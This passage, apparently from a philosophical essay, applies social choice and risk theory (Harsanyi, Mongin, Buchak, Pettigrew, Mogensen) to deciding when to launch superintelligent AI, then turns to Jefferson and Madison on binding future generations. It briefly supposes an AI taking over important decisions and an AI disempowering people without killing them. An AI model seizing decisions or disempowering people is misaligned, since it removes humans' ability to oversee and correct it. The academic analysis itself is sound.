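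The three could vote on which rule to use, but each would probably vote according to the date each rule gives. Martin and Lena both do better under majority rule than under a total or a priority rule, so a majority would choose majority rule. Growiec and Prettner raise a related problem. An AI that took over the important decisions and tried to maximise human welfare would have to decide how much weight to give each person's welfare, and some people would disagree with its weights. Growiec and Prettner think many people could fare badly even if the AI's goals were broadly right.

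### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning their expected value when every outcome gets a number that reflects her own preferences.
2. Society ranks gambles in the same way, using numbers of its own.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society is indifferent too.

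Society's number for any outcome must therefore be a weighted sum of the numbers individuals give it, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler point out in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that Harsanyi's framework also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The third premise is closely related to the ex ante Pareto principle, which holds that if every person prefers one gamble to another, society should too. Adding that principle to the premises rules out a society that ignores everybody or counts people's interests against them.

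An example shows how the premises lead to a sum. A doctor has medicine worth ten extra years of life. She can give it all to Ruth, give it all to Lena, or split it so that each gets five years. Ruth and Lena each judge an option by how many extra years they can expect from it. If the doctor tosses a coin for the whole supply, each can expect five years, so both are indifferent between the toss and the split. By the third premise, society is indifferent too. By the second premise, the toss is halfway in value between giving everything to Ruth and giving everything to Lena, so the split must also be halfway. If giving everything to Ruth is as good as giving everything to Lena, then splitting the medicine is equally good.

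Anyone who thinks sharing is better has to reject a premise. One option is to care about how the years end up being distributed, as a planner does if she prefers the split to the toss because the toss leaves one person with nothing. She rejects the third premise, since neither Ruth nor Lena minds which the doctor does. She must also reject the ex ante Pareto principle, because if the winner of the toss got an extra week, Ruth and Lena would both prefer the toss, but the planner would still choose the split.

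Another option is to care about each person's chances. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the medicine to Ruth, even if it makes no difference who gets it. But the second premise implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either, so someone who agrees with Diamond has to give up that premise. A standard reply is that if the coin favours Ruth, the planner is again about to hand her everything and seems to have the same reason to toss again. This reply isn't very convincing, because Lena has now had her chance.

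Giving Ruth double weight, by contrast, satisfies all three premises, because the result is still a weighted sum. Majority rule satisfies the third premise but conflicts with the second, which requires a consistent ranking. Suppose one voter prefers launching now to launching later, and later to never. Another prefers later to never, and never to now. A third prefers never launching, but if a launch must happen, she wants it now, while she can still benefit. Two of the three prefer now to later, two prefer later to never, and two prefer never to now, so the group's preferences form a cycle with no favourite. Vetoes also conflict with the second premise, because society cannot rank two dates when Ruth prefers one and Lena the other.

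The theorem supports adding up life-years less strongly than it appears to. It doesn't determine the weights, so it is equally compatible with 1.9 years and 5.9. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, by asking what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anybody. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the numbers in the theorem describe only how people choose between gambles and needn't measure how well their lives go. If Sen is right, we could accept all three premises and still not know whether the sum measures anything worth maximising.

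### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The case for following unanimous preferences is much weaker when people disagree about the odds. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. Both want to fight, so both must be that confident, and at least one is badly mistaken. The ex ante Pareto principle still implies that society should prefer the duel, because both men do.

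Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but not their reasons for it. Without assuming that anyone is irrational, he argues that a planner needs a reason to prefer an option beyond the fact that people prefer it. Someone may prefer to keep smoking, for instance, though they would be better off if they stopped. The planner therefore has to look at why people hold their preferences. If their reasons contradict one another, she can't adopt them all, and she can't rely on the agreement to decide what to do.

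A launch could produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose Lena thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1%. She is young and content, so she values a successful launch at 1 and counts a failed one as a loss of 90. Ruth thinks the chance is 50%, but she is ill, so she values success at 10 and counts failure as a loss of only 5. Both favour launching:

Lena: 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 90 = 0.09

Ruth: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

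Now suppose a planner averages their estimates, which gives a 25.5% chance of catastrophe, and adds up their stakes, which gives a gain of 11 and a loss of 95. The expected gain is 0.745 × 11, or about 8.2, and the expected loss is 0.255 × 95, or about 24.2. The planner would refuse to launch, although both people she acts for want the launch to go ahead.

The reversal happens because Lena is optimistic and Ruth is willing to gamble. Lena would oppose the launch if she thought the risk was above about 1.1%, while Ruth would support it at any risk up to 67%. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that a panel of experts could unanimously prefer one option while their averaged probabilities and values favoured another. He thought the averages were the better guide.

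Gilboa and colleagues report proofs that, when people differ in both their beliefs and their values, no method can always follow unanimous preferences, rank gambles by expected utility and avoid making one person a dictator. They blame the requirement that society follow every unanimous preference, and don't treat the result as an excuse for governments to ignore minorities. They instead require society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved, as with the toss of a fair coin. From this weaker requirement they prove that society's values must be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

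This makes averaging defensible but doesn't require equal weights. If the planner gave Lena's estimate more than about 81% of the weight, the combined risk would be low enough for the launch to go ahead. The decision then depends on whose judgement of the danger deserves more trust, which a rule for combining preferences can't determine.

The launch differs from the duel because Ruth and Lena would both want to launch if they both thought the risk was 1%. No single estimate of the odds could make both gentlemen want to fight, because if one is likely to win, the other is likely to die. Some economists would give unanimity more weight in cases like the launch, because people could agree on the reasons as well as the conclusion. That seems reasonable if someone has grounds for believing the 1%. Without such grounds, the possibility that both could be right is little reassurance, because half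 of the people concerned think the risk is 50 times higher.

A planner who overruled Ruth and Lena would still owe them an explanation. She should begin by telling each of them what the other believes. Lena might then change her mind and agree with the planner. If Lena has heard Ruth's reasons and still thinks the risk is 1%, overruling her looks more like paternalism. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for democracy too, but not one serious enough to call into question the people's right to decide. A unanimous vote to launch could therefore give the planner permission to go ahead without giving her much evidence that the launch would be good for the voters.

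Unanimous opposition can be spurious as well. One person might want to ban advanced AI because he expects it to kill everyone, while another thinks it is harmless but wants it banned because it will put him out of work. If the first person is right about the danger, the ban may be wise, but the second person's support for it is not evidence of that danger.

### One chance in ten that everyone dies

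Even if everyone agrees about the odds, a planner still has to decide whether a 10% chance of killing everyone is as bad as the certain death of a random tenth of the population. The two are equally bad if judged by expected totals, which is why Jones's planner treats them alike, as does Bostrom in his footnote about the expected fraction of people killed.

A critic on LessWrong used that footnote against Bostrom. He imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the launch-or-never model, this is as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the long life. Almost anyone would find the certain massacre horrifying. Yet it leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so someone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse. The critic concluded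 that anyone who rejects the massacre must reject the gamble too, and added that the same argument applies to the smaller risks in the later models.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, which doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the consequences were equally good. A random massacre gives everyone an equal chance of surviving but leaves people with extremely unequal lives.

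The last reply exposes a gap in the critic's argument. The massacre is horrifying partly because the survivors get their long lives through other people's deaths. In the gamble, everyone has the same fate, so nobody benefits from another person's death. The gamble could therefore be worse for humanity's future without being as unjust. This doesn't justify taking a 97% risk, but it means our horror at the massacre is not a reliable measure of how bad the gamble is.

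The evolutionary case against shared risks holds even if they never wipe out a population. Suppose that in each generation, every parent has either one surviving child or three, with equal probability. If the parents' luck is independent, a large population doubles each generation and is about a million times larger after 20 generations. If they all have the same luck, a typical run has ten good generations and ten bad ones, and the population grows only by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Each parent faces the same odds in both cases, but sharing the risk makes the typical population about 18 times smaller.

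In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how the risk of individual death and the risk of human extinction affect people's patience. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of dying each year and humanity has a further 1% chance of dying out. Someone who cares only about herself gives next year's consumption about 3% less weight than this year's, because she may not be alive to enjoy it, whichever danger kills her. A family line that replaces everyone who dies gives it only 1% less weight, because only extinction would end the line.

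They conclude that when people recognise a higher risk of extinction, they become more impatient and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. This is plausible for a danger that returns every year and makes the whole future less likely to arrive, but much less so for a single launch. If the future at stake is the same, removing a 10% risk of extinction on launch day is worth twice as much as removing a 5% risk.

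These arguments explain why people might fear shared risks more, but they assume that people have descendants. If Ruth, Martin and Lena were the only people who would ever live, and cared only about their own lifespans, none of them would care whether they risked dying separately or together. The case for avoiding shared risk rests mostly on the interests of later people, or on living people's wish for humanity to continue. A planner who leaves out both has little reason to treat a one-in-ten chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

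Ralph Keeney, who studied public decisions about risk, showed in 1980 that a preference for spreading risks evenly conflicts with a preference for avoiding catastrophes. Suppose one plan will certainly kill Ruth and spare Lena, while another gives each of them a separate 50% chance of dying. Both plans have an expected death toll of one, and many people would think the second fairer. But the second has a 25% chance of killing both women and a 25% chance of killing neither. If all that matters about the outcome is the number of deaths, anyone who prefers the even spread must prefer a gamble between no deaths and two deaths to the certainty of one.

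The economist Marc Fleurbaey reached a similar result from concern for how people's lives turn out. In "Assessing Risky Social Situations" (2010), he argued that we should compare how well off people will be once the uncertainty is over. Two people who share one coin toss will end up equal whichever way it lands, but if they bet against each other, one is certain to end up worse off. Someone who dislikes inequality should therefore prefer the shared toss. Fleurbaey would also follow people's own preferences about gambles when they are certain to end up equal, which is roughly the situation in a launch that either works for everybody or kills everybody.

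This is a good reason to share dangers fairly when most people will survive them, but a poor reason to worry less about extinction. If a launch failed and a rescuer could save only one person aboard, saving her would make the outcome less equal, but nobody would think that a reason to let her die. Equality has very little value when everyone is dead, and I doubt it could outweigh even a modest wish for humanity to survive.

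The weight a planner gives to shared deaths can change the launch date considerably. Suppose she gives the years lost in a failed launch twice the weight of years lost to ordinary deaths, because they are lost all at once. Martin's best wait then rises from 9.4 years to about 16, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 9%. Each further doubling of the weight adds 6.6 years to the wait.

### How much preferences can tell a planner

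To apply any of these rules, we need to know what people want or what would be good for them, and asking them is an unreliable way to find out. Their answers may rest on mistakes about the risk. But if a planner corrects those mistakes using her own estimate, the preference she attributes to Lena will partly be her own opinion.

People also adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has always expected to die at about 80 may say she has no wish to live longer, but might feel differently if a treatment existed. Preferences that favor a launch can adapt too. An engineer who has spent ten years building dangerous systems may have grown used to a risk that would have appalled him when he started. It would therefore be unfair to dismiss only the preferences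 that count against a launch.

Asking people for their preferences can affect the answers they give. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the common assumption that an AI system should satisfy the combined preferences of the people it serves. They argue that people often construct a preference from their values and reasons when they have to choose, instead of consulting a ranking they already have. The wording of a question can therefore matter. The same launch may get more support if it is described as having a "90% chance of saving everyone" than if it is described as having a "10% chance of killing everyone". People also misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Some may have no settled preference between a longer life for themselves and a safer world for their children, because they see no common scale for comparing them.

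Adding up people's answers also gives them a reason to exaggerate if they know that strong feelings will count for more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this among the difficulties of trying to maximise combined preferences. Majority voting on a launch date largely avoids the problem, but only by ignoring how strongly people feel. A planner could make exaggeration harder by calculating Ruth's stake from her medical records instead of asking her. But that would measure Ruth's life expectancy, and the planner might miss that she cares more about her grandchildren.

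Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate standards for many different AI systems, each suited to its role, instead of aligning one powerful system with everyone's combined preferences. A medical assistant and a legal adviser could follow different rules, and people with different values could use different assistants. This makes sense for ordinary AI products, but it helps less with a launch that might kill everyone, because the launch can't happen in four months for Ruth and in 13 years for Lena.

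Negotiation would still have the advantage over a poll that people would have to give their reasons. If Ruth and Lena told a pollster only that they wanted a launch, they would seem to hold the same view. If they also had to say how likely they thought the launch was to kill them, the planner would learn that one was willing to take the risk and the other hardly believed in it.

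## Which attitude to risk to adopt on behalf of others

Suppose Ruth and Lena agree that a launch has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and agree about how good a successful launch would be. They could still disagree about whether to launch, because one of them may worry more about the worst outcome than the other does. A planner acting for both then has to decide how cautious to be.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates this kind of caution with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species exactly as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has a slightly higher expected value, but few people would call her irrational for choosing the first. Diminishing returns can't explain that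 choice. She makes it because she gives extra weight to the possibility of seeing no new species.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak built this kind of caution into a theory of rational choice in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To value a gamble, a person starts with its worst outcome, because she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight r(q), where q is her chance of getting at least that much. If there are three outcomes, worth u₁, u₂ and u₃ from worst to best, the gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

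u₁ + r(q₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(q₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The risk function r describes her attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², she is cautious, and a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value.

Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing a woman immediately, a 30% chance of giving her 100 more years and a 60% chance of giving her 1,400. She has a 90% chance of getting at least 100 years, and a 60% chance of getting another 1,300. The launch's expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.6 × 1,300 = 870 years. With r(q) = q², the launch is worth 0.81 × 100 + 0.36 × 1,300 = 549 years.

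If she must choose between 40 sure years and a launch that either kills her immediately, with probability p, or gives her 1,400 years, she should accept the launch when

r(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The table shows the highest risk she would accept under different attitudes. The last column applies a 3% discount rate, which reduces Bostrom's two life expectancies to values of 18 and 33 years.

| Risk function | Years she would need from a coin flip to give up 40 sure years | Highest p, 40 years against 1,400 | Highest p, 18 years against 33 |
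|---|---|---|---|
| √q (risk-seeking) | 57 | 99.9% | 69% |
| q (expected value) | 80 | 97% | 44% |
| q² (cautious) | 160 | 83% | 25% |
| q^2.585 (very cautious) | 240 | 75% | 20% |

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, suggests that a person may reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. The last row of the table fits this limit. Even in that row, someone who doesn't discount would accept a 75% chance of death, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40.

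Buchak's theory also allows for a common pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery in which 89 of 100 tickets pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay under either option, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Expected utility theory implies that those tickets shouldn't affect a person's decision, but in Buchak's theory they can, because they determine whether one of the options is a sure thing.

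### Defaulting to caution

Buchak thinks that when we decide for someone else, we should use that person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume they have the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that the aim is to make a choice that nobody affected could reasonably reject as too risky.

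An earlier version, Mogensen's 2022 working paper, describes an example Buchak uses to support this. An acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave her in moderate pain if she has a spasm and mild pain if she has a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks that if you don't know your acquaintance's attitude to risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

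Nobody knows how cautious future people will be, so Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting them should give much more weight to the worse outcomes. She proposes this for climate policy as an alternative to the Precautionary Principle, one that also takes account of what precautions cost.

Pettigrew finds her default too strict because it would forbid us to take a risk for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they were cautious enough to refuse it. He would instead combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to the more cautious ones. In his example, eight climbers are roped together on a mountain, and all of them will be badly injured if the leader falls. The leader can't consult the others but knows that three of the group would turn back and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

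Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, call the idea of combining people's attitudes to risk "undermotivated". They see little reason to adopt a person's attitude to risk when making decisions that affect her interests, if that attitude is only her way of pursuing her goals and not part of what is good for her. They allow that legal proxies and elected representatives may be exceptions. They also see no principled reason to give extra weight to caution, since people can complain that a choice made on their behalf was too cautious as well as too risky.

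They think consent explains the climbing case better. The leader should turn back because the others haven't agreed to a serious risk of injury. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, without first finding out how cautious she is.

Consent explains both cases more naturally, but neither a launch nor a ban will ever have everyone's consent, so whoever chooses between them must adopt some attitude to risk.

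### An argument for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge longtermists who accept total utilitarianism and therefore want to prevent extinction. His argument that they should hasten it instead has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends.
2. That theory is Buchak's.
3. In applying it, we should measure outcomes by total happiness, and use a risk attitude that combines those of the people affected, with extra weight for the cautious.
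4. The theory then recommends giving money to a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity, rather than doing nothing or giving to one that works to prevent extinction.

The fourth premise comes from a model with four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy life for one person.

| Future | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
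| A middling future | About 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10^4 |
| A billion years of misery | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

In the miserable future, most people live in constant pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. The happy future is a hundred times more likely, so survival is a very good gamble by expected value. But suppose we use r(q) = q^1.5, which Pettigrew considers only moderately cautious. The weight of the happy future is then (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. The weight of the miserable one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5, or about 15 in 100 million. The miserable future therefore has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, which makes extinction the better prospect.

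Pettigrew does not recommend this. He expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the longtermists' values or their ethics, and says he is agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

He finds that the result holds however likely extinction is to begin with, but depends heavily on how unlikely the long happy future is. If that future had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, happiness would still be a hundred times more likely than misery. But the weights would be about 3.2% for happiness and 0.15% for misery, and survival would be a much better gamble than extinction. Someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of a wonderful future can therefore be quite cautious and still want humanity to survive.

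Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that even people who mainly want to avoid the miserable future needn't hasten extinction. They could instead work to prevent permanent tyranny, for example, which would make better futures more likely. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could end humanity peacefully, because too many people want children. More realistic methods, such as war or a rush towards dangerous AI, could increase the chance of misery, since an AI might disempower people without killing them.

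### When everyone prefers the worse result

Simon Blessenohl (2020) found a more general problem in "Risk Attitudes and Social Choice". When people have different attitudes to risk, a planner must sometimes choose between an act that everyone prefers and an act that is sure to turn out better.

Pettigrew gives an example of this kind, which works equally well in a medical setting. A doctor has two patients, Ruth and Lena, and can give each of them one drug. The risky drug gives 20 extra years if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. The safe drug would give Ruth nine extra years or Lena eight.

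| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky drug for Ruth, safe drug for Lena | Ruth 20, Lena 8 | Ruth 0, Lena 8 |
| Safe drug for Ruth, risky drug for Lena | Ruth 9, Lena 20 | Ruth 9, Lena 0 |

Ruth ranks the drugs by expected years, so she prefers the risky drug, worth ten years to her, to the safe drug's nine. Lena's risk function is q², so the risky drug is worth only five years to her, and she prefers the safe drug's eight. Both therefore want the doctor to give Ruth the risky drug and Lena the safe one. But the result is sure to be better if the doctor swaps the drugs. Whoever takes the risky drug gets 20 years on heads and none on tails, while the safe drug gives Ruth nine years but would give Lena only eight.

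The two women agree about the odds, so the doctor can't dismiss their unanimity as spurious. A doctor who accepts the ex ante Pareto principle has to follow their wishes, but one who cares only about how many years people get, and not who gets them, has to overrule the women.

Pettigrew replies that every plausible decision theory leads to the same conflict if it ranks outcomes by total welfare, so the problem isn't specific to his argument. Mogensen accepts that a utilitarian may overrule the two women, but not that respect for their attitudes to risk can justify doing so.

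One way to avoid the problem is to hold that an outcome's value depends on more than people's welfare. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, argues that such views either give welfare too little importance in some way, or favour some people over others because of their attitudes to risk even when a choice involves no risk. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, proves that if society must become more cautious whenever its members do, and must follow their unanimous preferences, then its attitude to risk has to match that of a single individual.

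### People who exist in only some outcomes

Mogensen's main objection is that Pettigrew adds up everyone's happiness in each outcome before applying a shared risk attitude to the totals. A planner could instead work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk attitude, and then combine the results. Mogensen argues that only the second method respects people's attitudes, because it gives each person's attitude weight in judging that person's own prospects. In the medical example, it favours the treatment that both women want. But a total utilitarian can't use it, because it sometimes recommends an option that is sure to produce less total happiness.

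The second method also fails when a gamble affects who will exist. To work out how good a gamble is for someone, we need to know how well her life goes in each possible outcome, and there is no such value for an outcome in which she never exists. This problem arises for nearly everyone in the distant future. Mogensen considers three ways to supply the missing value.

In respecting people's attitudes to risk, a planner could count only people who are certain to exist. Mogensen finds this perfectly reasonable, with other moral principles covering everyone else, but it would make respect for risk attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

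She could treat never existing as a welfare level of zero. Some philosophers defend this, but Mogensen finds it incredible and compares it to the idea that logic has a temperature.

Or she could judge each person's prospects assuming that person exists, combine the results for each possible population, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population there will be. Mogensen borrows a counterexample from Timothy Luke Williamson in which three outcomes are equally likely and everyone's risk function is q².

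| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Never exists | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Never exists |

Each outcome has a different population, so the rule uses the totals of 4, 10 and 10. The gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 6, or about 6.7.

Now suppose Csaba also exists in the third outcome, with a life worth 1, and nothing else changes. The second and third outcomes then contain the same three people, so the rule groups them together and evaluates each person's prospects within the group. Afryea and Beom-seok each have a 50% chance of 10, which counts as 2.5, and Csaba has a 50% chance of 1, which counts as 0.25. The group is worth 5.25 instead of 10, and the whole gamble is worth only about 4.6. The rule therefore values the gamble much less after a worthwhile life is added, even though no one is worse off.

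Mogensen says he knows of no rule that respects people's attitudes to risk as we would want when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it can vary. Such a rule may still exist. The difficulty can also be avoided by assigning non-existence a value of zero for the person, but this implies that people can be worse off for never having existed. Until someone finds a better rule, respect for later people's attitudes to risk gives us no clear reason to be cautious about the long-run future, let alone to end it.

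Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise another difficulty, which is that our choices affect how cautious later people are. In one of their examples, a couple can have a child now, who would be equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, or a different child later, who would certainly have a satisfactory life. Either choice would be wrong by the standards of the child they have, because the first child would grow up cautious and the second would grow up bold. Transformative AI could change how people grow up at least as much as the couple's choice does.

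### A developer choosing for everyone

Mogensen's objection doesn't allow a developer to ignore the attitudes of people now alive. They already exist, so even if a launch kills them, there is a fact about how well their lives have gone.

On Buchak's principle, the developer's own attitude to risk should count only as one person's among eight billion. This could make a large difference. In the last column of the first table, a developer whose risk function was √q would launch at a 60% risk of killing everyone, while people whose risk function was q² would refuse anything above 25%. Developers and the public may actually differ in this way if Growiec and Prettner are right that the people in charge are unusually bold.

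Pettigrew also considers a version of his argument in which each person uses her own risk attitude when making moral decisions. That version would let a risk-tolerant developer take large risks with everybody's lives. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh have doubts about deferring to other people's risk attitudes, but they think deference may be appropriate for a proxy. A developer who claims to act on humanity's behalf is claiming to be something like its proxy, so those doubts may not justify ignoring humanity's attitudes to risk. A developer who makes no such claim is exposing people to a risk of death that they haven't agreed to.

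It is less clear that a cautious developer should wait. Buchak's theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes of every option, including delay. If a pause could lead to permanent tyranny, and people would find such tyranny worse than death, a very cautious person might prefer to launch.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this kind of caution can even count against waiting for a useful new option. They imagine two planets with a 30% chance that both civilisations will become terrible and a 70% chance that both will become wonderful. A planner with a risk function of q² thinks the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet, so she intends to end civilisation on her own planet. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that she will be able to end civilisation on the other planet too. Yet according to her theory, she should act now. Waiting halves the chances of both a terrible and a wonderful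 result on the other planet, but it reduces the weight of the wonderful result much more, from 0.49 to 0.12, than that of the terrible one, from 0.51 to 0.28.

Buchak's kind of caution also hardly affects the best launch date in Bostrom's model, at least for people who care only about their own lifespans. In the example where the average person's best wait is 9.4 years, applying r(q) = q² to her possible lifespans barely changes that wait, and the most cautious function in the table gives 9.5 years. She would miss the long life that a successful launch offers whether she died while waiting or in the launch, so however cautious she is, she mostly wants the best chance of surviving until a launch that succeeds.

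The answer changes if a planner adds up everyone's years before applying the risk function. In a large population, ordinary deaths during the wait are a predictable loss, while a failed launch kills everyone still alive. With r(q) = q², the best wait is then about 15 years, and the risk at launch is 10% instead of 19%. But if everyone were like the average person and had that risk function, each would prefer to launch after 9.4 years, so the planner could not justify the extra wait as respect for their caution about their own lives.

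## When one generation can bind the next

A planner who chooses how much risk to take on later people's behalf makes one decision for them. A generation can also restrict the decisions they make for themselves. Binding, in this sense, means limiting what later people may do, or can do, by a decision they took no part in. People do it in four main ways:

- By command. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity. Lawyers call a clause entrenched if it is harder to change than ordinary law, and this one is as entrenched as a clause can be.
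- By cost. A government that borrows money for 50 years leaves some of the repayments to people who had no vote on the loan. They could refuse to pay, but lenders would then charge them more or stop lending.
- By removing options. Mining companies dug up most of Nauru's phosphate in the twentieth century, and no later parliament can vote it back.
- By shaping what people want. Teachers in Brittany once punished children for speaking Breton, and many of those children grew up to speak only French to their own. Their descendants are free to learn Breton, but few do.

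One generation's commands bind the next only if later officials carry them out. Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025), who proposed the Mediated Subjection View of how the dead can rule the living, argue that one generation can subject another to its laws only if this condition is met. Using up a resource, such as the ore in a mine, limits later generations without anyone's cooperation. Schooling may be the hardest kind of binding to escape, because it shapes what people want, and people rarely feel bound by wishes they think of as their own.

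### Jefferson's 19 years

The classic dispute is mostly about laws and debts. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it to be self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and keep what it produces without using up the property itself. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land returns to society, and his heirs hold it only because the law gives it to them. If he had a natural right to charge his debts to the next holder, he could spend several generations' income in his lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

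Jefferson thought a society has no more rights than its members do, so the same limit applies to a nation. He first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, but at 54 only a debt lasting one. Real people come of age and die at different times, so he then asked how long it takes for half the adults alive on a given day to die. Using the naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths, he calculated that a society with that many births every year would have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and eight months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that no nation can validly extend a debt beyond that. He thought every constitution and law also expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces one for longer does so by force and not by right.

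In one of Jefferson's examples, Louis XV's generation borrows money in Genoa and spends it on eating, drinking and making merry. The lenders get no interest for 19 years and then 12⅝% a year for ever. These terms are equivalent to a 5% loan with no payments for 19 years, because the debt grows to about 2.53 times its original size and 5% of that is about 12⅝% of the original. Half the adults who spent the money are dead before the first payment is due, and Jefferson thought their successors owed the lenders nothing.

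His limit depends on how long people live. In a rich country today, the same method would give perhaps 35 years. If everyone's risk of death fell to 0.07% a year, the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch of superintelligence, it would give nearly 1,000. Yet if one child were born each year for every hundred people, people born after a vote would outnumber those who were alive for it within about 70 years. For the next nine centuries, most people would live under laws made before they were born, and those laws would still be valid under Jefferson's rule. He tied the limit to the deaths of the people who made the law, which makes sense only if people die about as fast as others are born.

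### Madison's answer

Madison replied on 4 February 1790 in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, calling the idea a great one but giving reasons to doubt it. His best reason was that nature may give the living the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit the improvements that earlier people made to it. Madison held that anyone who benefits from these improvements must accept the obligations that come with them. Some debts are incurred mainly for the sake of later generations, such as those from fighting off a conqueror, and he thought the United States' own debt might be one of them. In his view, fairness requires only that later people do not owe more than they were given. He added that few nations' debts would pass even this test.

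This is a better principle than a fixed term of years. Under it, Jefferson is right about the Genoese loan, because a feast leaves nothing behind for the people who have to pay for it. But a country can also spread the cost of a harbour over the 60 years people will use it.

Madison also expected the 19-year limit to do harm. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each revision, and if they could not agree on a new constitution in time, the country might have no government. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so they would lapse with those laws. As each expiry date approached, nobody could be sure what a farm was worth. Shrewd speculators would profit, and everyone else would have less reason to work steadily.

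He saw no way to avoid these results except through tacit consent, the doctrine that people agree to established laws if they don't openly object. He admitted that this doctrine was dangerous but doubted that any society could do without it. He argued that majorities have no natural right to rule. People must first agree to be bound by them, and in strict theory that agreement has to be unanimous. A woman who comes of age today never took part in that agreement. If her silence can't count as consent, a majority of her contemporaries can't bind her any more than a majority of the dead can. Jefferson would have found this hard to answer, because his scheme relies on majority votes.

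### Paine, Burke and the French constitution

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for destroying their inherited institutions. He also denied that the English had a right to choose their own rulers, citing the declaration in which Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever.

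Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* (1791) that Parliament had a right to act for the people it represented, but not for later generations. Under English law, he argued, even a father could not control his son past the age of 21, so Parliament could hardly control everybody's descendants. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies.

Paine and Jefferson disagreed, however, about laws that later people are free to repeal. Paine thought that such laws draw their force from the living, whose failure to repeal them "passes for consent". He objected only to laws that claimed to be permanent. Jefferson denied that the power to repeal was enough. He argued that unequal representation, bribery and factional control of assemblies can keep a bad law in force long after most people have turned against it.

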